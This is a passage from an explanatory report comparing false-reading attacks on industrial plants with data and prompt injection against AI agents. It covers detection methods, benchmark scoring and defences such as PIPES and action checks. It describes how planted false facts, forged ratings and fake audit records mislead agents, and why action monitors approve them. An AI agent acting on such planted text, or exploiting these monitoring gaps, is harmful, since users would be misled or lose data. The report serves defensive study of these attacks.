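Public databases of AI incidents don't settle the question. Counting unsupported entries, such as the OECD's on the payment site, would overstate the harm, and the databases would still miss any loss that nobody recognised.

Industrial attacks are easier to learn about than attacks on AI agents, partly because the public notices blackouts and partly because governments investigate. National agencies examined the attacks on American controllers, French supermarkets and the Polish heating plant, and published their findings. Companies have no comparable general duty to report that an AI agent followed planted text or treated it as true.

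The industrial reporting rules have gaps too. Grubbs and colleagues note that the US Congress left a requirement to report attacks on critical infrastructure out of its defence act for 2022. Weiss complained in 2021 that reporting rules tended to cover data breaches rather than damaged equipment. Such rules might cover an assistant that leaked personal data, but the resulting reports would not necessarily show that planted text caused the leak.

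### Physics, shared weaknesses and speed

A convincing false reading in a plant has to agree with the physical process. In the tank example, the level should rise at a known rate while the pump runs. Real plants have many such relationships between pumps, flows and levels, but these protect the plant only if someone checks them. Text is much less constrained. The wording of a comment does not determine who posted it, so a forged author name need not conflict with anything else on the page.

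Attackers have often had to tailor industrial attacks to one site. Stuxnet stopped running if it didn't find the exact software and equipment it targeted, according to Hemsley and Fisher. AI agents run on a small number of models, so the same planted text may work on many users' agents. If a million agents read a page and each had a one in a thousand chance of being misled, the page would mislead about 1,000 of them. Standard industrial products carry a similar risk. The French attack, for example, reached about 700 sites.

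A vendor can repair a shared AI product for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues (2021) observe in *Industrial and Critical Infrastructure Security* that industrial devices stay in service for many years and often run outdated software. Most of the French refrigeration systems no longer received updates.

Physical processes often leave people time to react. Grubbs and colleagues describe an intruder at a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021 who tried to raise the level of lye from 100 to 11,000 parts per million. A supervisor saw the change on screen and reversed it. Even if nobody had noticed, the water would have taken at least another 24 hours to reach customers, and automatic tests would have raised an alarm. By contrast, an AI agent can send a confidential file in seconds, and nobody can reliably get it back.

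Physical harm can be fast or permanent. A short circuit can damage a power line before anyone can act, and no one can restore a shattered centrifuge, whereas a user can often cancel an order or undo a change to a program. The risk depends more on what an agent has permission to do than on whether it is an industrial machine or an AI system.

### Whether access explains the difference

Industrial attacks that rely only on false readings may be rare because an attacker who can falsify a sensor can usually send commands as well. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) tests attack detection in four scenarios that falsify a tank's level reading or manipulate a valve and pump. The same kinds of access, such as control of a network connection or a compromised controller, can make both kinds of attack possible. Similarly, someone standing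 beside the equipment could tamper with a gauge but could often turn the valve instead.

A simple comparison of costs shows why this matters. Let *A* be the cost of getting into a plant's control system, *L* the further cost of finding and supplying a harmful false reading, and *C* the further cost of sending a harmful command. Falsifying the reading is cheaper only if

*A* + *L* < *A* + *C*, which means *L* < *C*.

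The cost of getting in makes no difference, because the attacker pays it either way. Since a harmful reading can be hard to find, *L* is often larger than *C*. With an AI agent, the attacker can plant text at a small cost *w* without getting into the system at all. A lie is then cheaper than a break-in if

*w* + *L* < *A* + *C*,

which is likely whenever breaking in is difficult.

Breaking into a plant often takes a long time. Across 27 attacks in Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Insights*, the attackers were active for an average of 185 days before they disrupted anything. By contrast, the fake review that misled browser agents required only an ordinary account. But attackers with easy access don't always leave a system's rules intact. The American controllers attacked in 2026 were open to the internet, and hackers changed the controllers' logic because that access also let them reprogram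 the devices.

Radio systems are a useful test because an outsider can transmit to them without entering a building. At Maroochy, the radio channel carried both reports and commands, and Boden sent both. MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) reports that a student in Łódź, Poland, recorded and replayed the signals that controlled the city's trams, derailing four and injuring twelve people. Those signals were commands, so he did not need to falsify a reading.

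A satellite navigation signal is different because it gives a ship its position but cannot steer it. If the explanation is right, attacks through that channel should be pure, and there is some evidence of such attacks. Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) includes grounded and misdirected ships among its notable incidents and concludes that operators need independent checks on inputs such as GPS. If crews or autopilots steered by false positions, these were pure industrial cases in which outsiders could write to an input but not issue commands.

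Lviv fits this explanation less well, because in Dragos's account the attackers had enough access to replace the controllers' firmware but still falsified measurements. Two other factors probably also contribute to the rarity of recorded cases. Most attacks on industry are ransomware, and criminals who want a ransom have little reason to falsify a temperature reading. A pure attack also leaves the controller's program intact and may look like a broken sensor, so engineers could fix the sensor without suspecting an attack. Access explains why attackers who want to damage a plant usually send commands or change its logic, but nobody knows how many attacks have gone unnoticed.

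The same reasoning applies to attacks on AI agents, where an outsider who can plant a lie can also plant an order. If agents readily follow strangers' orders, an attacker has little reason to work out a convincing lie. Lies become more useful as models get better at refusing such orders. In the main experiment by Choi and colleagues, an attacker would have needed about 500 attempts per success against GPT-5.2 with planted orders, but two with forged facts. The gap may be smaller for newly written orders, but it gives attackers a reason to move towards pure cases.

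## Detecting false readings in industrial plants

A monitoring computer can use the physical relationships in a plant to estimate what each sensor should read, and raise an alarm when a reading differs much from that estimate. This works well against crude false readings but less well against an attacker who understands the process. It can also easily produce more false alarms than staff have time to investigate.

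### Predicting the next reading

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, divide this kind of detection into two steps. A model of the process predicts the next reading, ŷ. A statistical test then examines the residual, which is the difference between the prediction and the reading *y* that arrives:

*r* = *y* − ŷ.

Engineers can build the model from physical laws or fit it to data from normal running. For a water tank, the law is simple. The level *h* changes by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area *A* of the floor:

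*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + (*Q*in − *Q*out) ÷ *A*.

In the tank example, this gives a rise of 0.05 m each minute while the pump runs. Suppose the gauge sticks at 1.90 m while the tank is filling. The model starts from the last reading and predicts 1.95 m for the next minute, but the gauge still reads 1.90 m, so the residual is −0.05 m.

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. Real gauges waver a little, so the threshold can't be too low. If it is 0.06 m, the stuck gauge never sets off the alarm, because each residual is only 0.05 m. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds the residuals up:

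*S*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *S*ₖ + |*r*ₖ| − δ).

The allowance δ is slightly larger than the usual residual, so the sum stays near zero in normal running and grows only if the error persists. With an allowance of 0.02 m and an alarm limit of 0.10 m, the stuck gauge produces these values:

| Minutes since the gauge stuck | True level | Reading | Size of residual | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 m | 1.90 m | 0.05 m | 0.03 m |
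| 2 | 2.00 m | 1.90 m | 0.05 m | 0.06 m |
| 3 | 2.05 m | 1.90 m | 0.05 m | 0.09 m |
| 4 | 2.10 m | 1.90 m | 0.05 m | 0.12 m |

The alarm sounds in the fourth minute, 38 minutes before the tank would overflow.

The same test would detect the hole in the tank's wall, since the level stays at 2.5 m while the pump runs and the residual is again −0.05 m each minute. The alarm shows that the reading differs from the predicted level, but not whether the gauge or the wall is at fault.

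Urbina and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that the vast majority of it tested one residual at a time. In a longer report, *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (2016), they suggest that control theorists prefer such tests because theorems about them are easier to prove. In the team's own experiments, tests that accumulate residuals limited the damage better.

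### Meters that agree on the same falsehood

A power grid's control centre compares many meters with one another. It can't measure everything it needs, so it estimates the state of the grid, a list of unknown quantities *x*, from the meter readings *z*. In the simplified model that engineers often use,

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where the matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the state and *e* is the meters' ordinary error. The computer finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. If the leftover residual, *z* − *H*x̂, is too large, at least one meter is probably wrong.

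Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this check has a blind spot. If an attacker adds errors of the form *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any list of numbers, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + *c* and the residual becomes

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(x̂ + *c*) = *z* − *H*x̂.

This is the same residual as before, so the false readings pass whenever the true ones would have passed.

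A check that compares meter readings with a best estimate measures only whether the meters agree, so it misses false readings that match. Suppose a power line carries 100 megawatts and has two meters. If one correctly reports 100 and the other falsely reports 60, the best estimate is 80, both readings are 20 away from it, and the check raises an alarm. If both report 60, the best estimate is also 60, so the residual is zero and the check raises no alarm.

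Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack has strong requirements, because the attacker must know the grid's configuration, which is hard to obtain, and must alter the right meters. But the attacker may need to alter only a few. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, altering ten was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one of the estimated quantities.

The theorem also points to a remedy. Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, showed that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Such a set contains just enough meters to determine every unknown quantity. On the power line, either meter would do. If the attacker can't alter the first meter, it keeps reporting 100, and a second meter reporting 60 gives itself away. In symbols, if *H*ₚ is the part of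 *H* that belongs to the protected meters, an undetected attack needs

*H*ₚ*c* = 0,

and with a basic set the only solution is *c* = 0, which changes nothing.

Protecting meters can be expensive, because a large grid needs at least one protected meter for each of its many unknown quantities. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, also object that absolute protection is a "very strong assumption". They assume instead that each meter's safety depends on how much the defender spends on it. McQueen and Giani (2011), in *'Known Secure Sensor Measurements' for Critical Infrastructure Systems*, propose a cheaper mechanism that plants could design into new control systems or add to old ones in stages, but they present it as a first investigation.

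Where the monitor gets its data also matters. Urbina and colleagues point out that a monitor on the network between the controllers and the control room has to rely on the controllers to report accurately. At Natanz, such a monitor would have received the same recorded readings as the control room. A monitor placed between a controller and its sensors and valves can check the controller too.

Even there, detection requires some part of the control loop to be uncompromised. According to the same report, if any two of the controller, the sensor and the actuator are known to be uncompromised, a monitor can detect an attack on the third. An uncompromised sensor alone is usually enough, because its readings will show the effects of a bad command. An uncompromised controller or actuator alone may not be, because a false sensor reading can then hide the harm or make a harmful command look justified.

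### What no monitor can detect

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved more general limits for plants that linear equations can describe. Let *y*(*x*, *u*, *t*) be the readings at time *t* when the plant starts in state *x* and suffers attack *u*, with *u* = 0 for no attack. An attack is undetectable if there are two starting states, *x*₁ and *x*₂, for which

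*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every moment *t*.

In other words, a healthy plant that started differently would have produced exactly the same readings.

A tank gauge that has always read a metre low fits this definition, because a tank with an accurate gauge and a metre less water would give identical readings. No calculation on those readings can distinguish the two tanks, but the float switch can because it adds another measurement.

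The proofs cover three kinds of monitor. A static monitor uses only the readings from a single moment. It can't detect an attack that alters the physical process but leaves the meters accurate, because accurate meters always agree. For example, a reading of 2.5 m from the tank with the hole in its wall looks normal on its own. A dynamic monitor also uses the history of the readings and a model of how the plant changes, as the stuck-gauge test does. It is much harder to mislead, because false readings have to fit the model at every moment. An active monitor also sends test signals into the plant, but in the worst case it detects no more than a dynamic one.

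These results assume the attacker has full knowledge of the plant and its state at all times, which few intruders would have. But measurement noise makes detection harder, because an attacker in a real plant can also hide an error small enough to pass for noise, while the theorems concern readings that exactly match a healthy plant's.

### A secret signal that a recording lacks

If a plant is meant to stay in a steady state, an attacker who replays recorded sensor readings from normal operation may not produce unusual residuals, because the recording fits the model of normal operation. The control engineer Bruno Sinopoli, in an abstract for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this attack to intruders playing back old security video while they work. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed having the controller add a small random signal, or watermark, to its commands and check that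 the readings respond to it. A recording fails this check because it contains the response to an earlier signal.

Suppose the tank's controller tosses a coin each minute and runs the pump at either 0.55 or 0.45 cubic metres a minute. The level should then rise by 5.5 or 4.5 cm. A recording made on another day shows the right rise only half the time, so the chance that it matches the coin for ten minutes in a row is

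(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

The gauge has to be accurate enough to distinguish the two rises. With a noisier gauge, the check would need more time or a stronger signal.

The watermark worsens the plant's performance because it pushes commands slightly away from those the designers considered best. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) measures this loss with a standard score from control theory, which adds up squared deviations from the target and squared control effort, weighted as the plant's operator chooses. Because of the squares, doubling the strength of the random signal quadruples the loss it adds. In *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2018) weigh this loss against the ability to detect an attack, and give a procedure for finding the best signal even when the plant's exact behaviour is unknown at the start.

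Urbina and colleagues doubt that owners, whose income depends on running their plants efficiently, will welcome a deliberate disturbance. They add that some plants may not need one. Generators on a power grid constantly adjust to changing demand, so their ordinary commands already vary in ways that an old recording would not match.

A watermark also protects against only a limited range of attacks. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that any undetectable attacks remain undetectable whatever secret signal the monitor adds. Watermarks catch replay attacks because these are, in their terms, "not worst-case attacks".

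### How false alarms add up

A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent sounds low. But if a plant has 50 sensors, reads each one once a minute and tests every reading, the expected number of false alarms in a day is

50 × 1,440 × 0.001 = 72.

At one false alarm every 20 minutes, a plant that suffered one attack a year would have more than 26,000 false alarms for each real one. Staff would probably stop investigating long before the attack came. Reducing false alarms to one a day would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.0014 per cent.

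The percentage means little unless one knows how often the monitor decides. With one reading a second instead of one a minute, the same 0.1 per cent would produce 4,320 false alarms a day. Some tests also wait for more evidence before deciding, so the number of decisions varies. Urbina and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average time between false alarms, so that staff know how much work to expect.

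Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer, but it also gives an attacker more room to falsify readings without setting off the alarm.

### Test scores from a water treatment plant

Much of the evidence on detection comes from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It purifies water in six stages, each with a main controller and a backup. *SRLR* (2025), a study of attacks on controllers, describes the plant's public recordings. They contain data from 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal running and four days with attacks. About 12 per cent of the roughly 450,000 data points in the test set were recorded during an attack.

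Researchers usually train a detector on the normal days and test it on the others. They summarise the result with two shares. Precision is the share of flagged points that really were under attack, and recall is the share of attacked points that the detector flagged. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

*Anomaly Detection for Water Treatment System based on Neural Network* (2018) reports an F1 score of 0.812 for its detector, with a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.696. The detector found 25 of 34 attacks and raised seven false alarms. On average, it detected an attack after 11 per cent of the attack's duration had passed. According to the study, F1 gives too much credit for finding long attacks and too little for finding short ones, which can be just as dangerous.

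*A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) lists F1 scores of 0.879 and 0.889 for two other methods. It describes the SWaT recordings as probably the most widely used of their kind, but notes that almost no papers specify which version they used, so a small difference between published scores may not mean that one method is better.

A more serious problem is a scoring rule called point adjustment, which gives a detector credit for every point in an attack if it flags any one of them. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the rule as realistic because staff care whether the system detected an attack, not how many times. That is a reasonable aim, but the rule also rewards detectors that flag points at random.

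Suppose every attack lasts for 600 data points and a useless detector flags 1 per cent of all points by chance. It will flag at least one point in nearly every attack, since

1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998.

If attacks make up 12 per cent of the data, the detector's true F1 score is about 0.02. After point adjustment, its recall rises to 0.998, its precision to 0.93 and its F1 score to 0.96. This F1 score is higher than any of those above for real detectors, so an adjusted score can't be compared with an unadjusted one.

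*Position* (2024), a critique of research in this field, includes random predictions in its evaluation, which covers SWaT, to demonstrate the flaw. It concludes that some methods may score well under point adjustment merely because their output is noisy. Counting attacks found and false alarms raised, as the 2018 study did, is consistent with the argument for point adjustment but doesn't give noise the same advantage.

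The inflation varies with the data. *SRLR* also reports adjusted and unadjusted scores for four detectors on a system that keeps a power grid's frequency steady, where the adjustment raised F1 by less than 0.02. The adjustment raises F1 most when attacks are long and a detector's flags are scattered among them.

Some recent evaluations have avoided the rule. *PhaseNet++* (2026) divides the SWaT recordings into short windows and tests its detector on 2,080 normal windows and 546 attack windows, without adjustment. It sets the alarm threshold using only normal data, at a level that 99 per cent of normal windows stay below, so knowledge of the attacks can't influence the threshold.

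Other researchers have proposed new scoring rules, and *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) sets out a way to test whether these have flaws of their own. For each data series, the test compares the best of many random predictions with the best of six real detectors. If the random prediction gets at least 90 per cent of the detector's score, the rule has inflated the result on that series. A rule that does this on a quarter or more of the series counts as "gameable", and one that does it on no more than 5 per cent can count as robust.

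Even a correctly measured score can mislead, because attacks are far more common in the test data than in a real plant. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of attack windows and 1 per cent of normal ones. On the windows in *PhaseNet++*, it would raise about 491 true alarms and 21 false ones, so 96 per cent of its alarms would be right. In a plant where one window in 10,000 contains an attack, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be right.

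### Judging a detector by the harm it allows

The scores above also depend on which attacks the testers chose. Urbina and colleagues showed how much this choice matters in their own tests on SWaT. They began with simple attacks on the stage that controls the water's acidity. When they faked a high pH reading, the controller kept adding acid, and both the single-reading test and the CUSUM test raised an alarm. When they kept the acid pump running while its status showed it as off, only CUSUM detected it. CUSUM also caught several random attacks, so its detection rate in these tests was 100 per cent.

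The researchers then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays just below the threshold. Every detector has a detection rate of zero against such an attacker, so they proposed measuring how much harm the attacker could do without being noticed. Their measure compares the largest error that an undetected attack can cause in a given time with the average time between false alarms. If two detectors have equally frequent false alarms, the better one limits undetected attacks to a smaller error.

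They applied this measure to a SWaT tank in which the controller closes the inlet at 0.8 m and water overflows at 1.1 m. An undetected attack therefore had to create an error of 0.3 m to cause a spill. They ran 20 such attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, and measured false alarms during eight hours without an attack. Avoiding a spill with the single-reading test meant accepting a large number of false alarms, whereas CUSUM could avoid one with a false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

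They call that rate tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day from a single tank. The estimate is also rough, since eight hours at that rate would produce only about three.

The pH tests were less reassuring. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's filter membranes, and with every model, an attacker could eventually lower the pH that far without being detected. This took less than three minutes with the two weaker models and more than five with the best one.

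The measure is also hard to apply in practice because it requires the worst possible attack, which researchers may not find. Some attacks would also damage real equipment. Urbina and colleagues only simulated some attacks on pumps because rapid switching would have broken them. Researchers can test any attack in a simulation, but its false alarm rates are unreliable. Getting good rates takes data from working plants, where researchers can't run attacks.

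Still, engineers can use the result. With the best model in the pH example, a second safeguard, such as a separate meter that can stop the acid pump, would have about five minutes to act, compared with less than three with the other models.

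## Screening what AI agents read

A defender can check a tool result for attacks before an AI agent reads it, check how the model reacts to the text, or check the action the agent is about to take. In 2025, Google described defenses at all three points in its assistant Gemini. Classifiers screen incoming content for planted instructions, training makes the model less likely to obey any that get through, and the software asks the user to confirm some actions.

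Most screens for what agents read look for instructions, so they tend to miss false facts. PIPES, a screen from NVIDIA, instead checks each part of a tool result based on who supplied it and what it should contain.

### Filters and trained resistance

One way to screen tool results is a technique called Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), this cut the success rate of planted instructions from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent, though Spotlighting's developers warned that an attacker who knew a fixed marking could imitate it. A detector called DataSentinel adds its own test instruction and flags any incoming text that overrides it. It doesn't flag false claims, because they don't override any instruction.

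Developers can also train the model to ignore planted instructions and carry on with the user's request. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini this way, using an automated attacker to generate the instructions in realistic scenarios. This training may not help much against data injection, because an agent acting on false data is already carrying on with the user's request.

Planted text doesn't always mislead models, though. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a test in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. But in the study by Choi and colleagues, coding agents accepted malicious code after planted text led them to believe they had examined it themselves. This text may have been more convincing because it looked like the agent's own record rather than someone else's claim.

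### Why an action check approves a false picture

An action check is usually a second language model that reviews each tool call before the software runs it. Kariyappa and colleagues, who developed PIPES, built one for comparison. It received the user's request, the recent conversation history and the proposed call. It allowed calls the user had clearly authorised and refused those that came from an instruction in a tool result.

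Such a check tests whether *c* is a reasonable way to carry out *u*, given *h*. But *h* includes the tool results, so if one of them is false, the check relies on the same false information as the agent. What it checks is close to the test for a pure case, so an action check that relies only on the request and the history will tend to approve pure attacks, even when it works as intended.

A plant monitor that relies on the controllers' own reports has a similar weakness. An action check could work better if it retrieved the important facts itself from a source the attacker couldn't alter.

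### How PIPES checks a tool result

In the noodle example, the restaurant rated 3.9 claims a 4.9 rating in its tags, the short descriptions it writes for its own listing. Kariyappa and colleagues call this state corruption, because outside text corrupts the agent's picture of the world with a claim its source has no authority to make.

PIPES screens the listing with two checks before the agent reads it. The content check tests whether each piece contains the kind of information it should. The source check tests whether a piece contradicts a more trusted source.

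PIPES first uses ordinary software to divide the listing into fields. The software checks numbers and other fixed formats and treats them as trusted, so the platform's rating of 3.9 becomes a reference value. A language model then checks the free text against a description of what each field should contain and who writes it. The tags fail the content check because they should describe the restaurant, not report the platform's ratings, and they fail the source check because they contradict the 3.9. PIPES removes them, and the agent can choose the rival restaurant with a rating of 4.5.

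The tags would fail the content check even if the platform's rating were 4.9, because restaurants aren't entitled to report the rating. This lets PIPES catch some false claims without having to check whether they are true.

Emails and web pages are harder to screen because they can be about almost anything. For these, PIPES uses what the agent was doing to work out what to expect. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from the software site GitHub, PIPES expects a code from GitHub and treats an email from anyone else that offers one as a violation. It takes the sender from the mail system's record, so it should treat a forged sender in the body of an email as ordinary body text. This should help against agent data injection, although the experiments did not measure those forgeries separately.

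### What the PIPES experiments found

Kariyappa and colleagues used six test sets, each covering one kind of work. Three came from VitaBench, where agents order deliveries, use in-store services and book travel. The other three came from AgentDyn, which covers shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each set had between 20 and 69 attacks, for a total of 195.

The attacks were adaptive. A language model played the attacker and had up to ten attempts at each attack. After each failure, it revised the attack using the agent's reasoning and the defence's verdict, which is more information than a real attacker would normally have. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

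The figures below are average success rates for attacks on agents running on two models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Defence | What it examines | Gemma, VitaBench | Gemma, AgentDyn | Luna, VitaBench | Luna, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 89.4% | 80.0% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Action check | Proposed actions | 38.6% | 3.3% | 28.0% | 1.7% |
| PromptArmor | Tool results, for planted instructions | 19.1% | 48.3% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
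| DRIFT | Tool results and proposed actions | 17.9% | 5.0% | 14.1% | 0% |
| PIPES | Tool results, for content and source | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 0% |

Across all six sets, PIPES cut the average success rate against Gemma from 84.7 to 2.3 per cent. Of the 195 attacks, 167 succeeded without a defence and four with PIPES. Against Luna, the average fell from 21.6 to 1.1 per cent.

The action check's weakness is clearest with Luna on VitaBench, where it cut successful attacks only from 48 to 35. It did much better on AgentDyn, probably because the attackers' goals there were less related to the user's request. But even with no attack under way, the check reduced the share of AgentDyn shopping and GitHub tasks that Gemma completed from 95 to 70 per cent.

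PIPES did not lower Gemma's average score on ordinary tasks, which was 92.5 per cent with PIPES and 90.6 per cent without it. On VitaBench, the score is the share of a task's requirements that the agent met. The small rise is weak evidence that PIPES improves an agent's work, because most of it comes from one extra completed task in each of two sets of 20.

The small test sets also limit what the security results can show. No attack succeeded against PIPES in several sets of 20. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of no successes in 20 independent attacks would be

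(1 − *p*)²⁰,

which is still 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent. Zero in 20 is therefore compatible with a true rate well above zero, though the total of four successes in 195 is more reassuring.

A company might not get the same results with its own tools. PIPES needs a description of each field, and the test tools had none, so the researchers made their own from documentation and sample values before running any attacks. They expect toolmakers to publish such descriptions in future. If a description is missing or too broad, the content check has little to compare the field's contents against.

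The judge in PIPES is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, so it can make mistakes and an attacker may be able to fool it. In these experiments, Gemma 4 31B was both the judge and the attacker. A stronger attacker, or one with more than ten attempts, might succeed more often.

PIPES also lets through false information if it is the right kind, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more trusted. The false search results in the Potemkin experiments would probably pass, since an agent that searches for news about a law expects passages about that law.

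### How well leading models resist planted instructions

Developers now publish figures for how well their models resist planted instructions. These figures don't measure resistance to false facts, which was far lower for GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks in the company's own test, compared with 96.23 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent against Sol. The benchmark contains 1,810 attacks from public competitions in early 2026.

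Anthropic's models have done better still on a Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5, released in July. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. These figures may not be strictly comparable with OpenAI's, because the two companies may have used different attacks or safeguards.

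Two system cards from September cover newer Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the external benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

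None of these figures measures a particular user's chance of suffering an attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's percentages, which count successful attempts in test environments. A user's risk also depends on how often the agent encounters planted text and what it is allowed to do.

### One attempt and many

A success rate for 15 attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 15 works, so it is normally higher than the rate for one. How much higher depends on whether the weakness is spread evenly. If each attempt in scenario *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others, the average rate after *n* attempts across *N* scenarios is

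(1/*N*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ].

Suppose an attacker tries ten scenarios. In two of them each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, and in the other eight no attempt can succeed. The overall success rate is 10 per cent after one attempt and 20 per cent after 15. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance in every scenario, the rate after one attempt would still be 10 per cent, but after 15 it would be 79 per cent.

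Figures from February 2026 show that Claude Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable to attack in some scenarios than in others. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the success rate would have reached about 86 per cent after ten attempts. It was only 78.6 per cent after 200, so some scenarios must have resisted almost every attempt. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

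Repeated attempts don't fully explain the gap between OpenAI's two results for Astra. In the company's own test, 0.21 per cent of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in fifteen independent attempts would be 3.1 per cent, or lower if the weakness was uneven. The rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 8.5 per cent, so the benchmark's attacks were probably harder to resist.

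The rate for many attempts matters more when an attacker can email a thousand employees or plant text on hundreds of pages. If each try takes a lot of money or effort, or is likely to expose the attacker, the rate for one attempt matters more.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Many developers have tested their defences only on fixed lists of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried adaptive attacks and found that most of the published defences they examined did much worse than in their original tests. Urbina and colleagues found something similar in industrial plants, where a detector could catch every simple attack and still miss an attacker who knew its threshold.

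A defence can work better on one benchmark than on another. *PIPETTE* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested two existing ones, PIGuard and MELON, with the small model Qwen3-4B. They cut the average success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 3.33 and 3.86 per cent respectively, but attacks succeeded more often against both on a second benchmark. Spotlighting, another defence, hardly helped against one type of attack, which succeeded 45.71 per cent of the time with it and 46.19 per cent without it.

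This affects how much we can trust the developers' scores. OpenAI trained and evaluated Astra with the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, so the 99.79 per cent score may partly reflect familiarity with GPT-Red's attacks. Gray Swan's attacks are a better test because they came from outside the company, but they are a fixed list that people wrote for competitions held months before Astra's release. Attackers who could study Astra itself might succeed more than 8.5 per cent of the time.

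Public competitions let attackers adapt as they go. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in a Gray Swan competition, trying to take over an agent without its user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 per cent of attempts, and at least once against every model. The paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from British and American government institutes, but also from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it is not fully independent of the developers.

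Resistance has improved greatly since then, but nobody has shown that it will hold against new attacks. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Provenance in place of physics

A false reading from the tank's gauge has to fit the flow of water, but nothing similar limits what a restaurant can write in its tags. An agent can check some text by calculation, for example by adding up the items on an invoice to confirm its total, but it can't calculate whether a colleague approved the invoice.

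Provenance, or reliable information about who produced a piece of data, can partly make up for this. The source check in PIPES resembles the residual that a plant's monitor calculates. In the noodle example, the claimed rating of 4.9 is 1.0 higher than the reference value of 3.9. The reference value comes from the platform, which the restaurant cannot edit, rather than from a physical law.

An agent needs a trustworthy source for each fact that could change an important decision, just as a power grid needs enough protected meters to determine every unknown quantity. If the restaurant's tags listed a prize for the best noodles in the city, and the platform kept no record of prizes, the source check would have nothing to compare the claim with. The content check might also pass it, since a restaurant could reasonably mention a prize.

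A physical model can expose a false reading from a trusted gauge, because the reading has to fit the flow of water. Provenance establishes only who made a claim, so it can't expose a trusted source that is mistaken or that an attacker has taken over. If the restaurant bought enough fake reviews to raise its real rating to 4.9, PIPES would treat that number as trusted.

Provenance is also least useful where agents depend most on unfamiliar sources. A mail system can usually identify the account that sent a message, and a shopping platform can separate its own ratings from a seller's description. But an agent reading a page from an unfamiliar website may not have a more trusted source to check it against, and knowing which site published the page doesn't tell the agent whether its content is true.

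## Layered defences in plants and in AI agents

Every safeguard described so far lets some attacks through. A plant's monitor misses an attacker who stays just below its alarm threshold, and PIPES accepts a false claim if it doesn't contradict more trusted information. Layered defence combines several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. How well it works depends largely on whether a single cause can defeat them all.

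### What independence is worth

Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which stops 90 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

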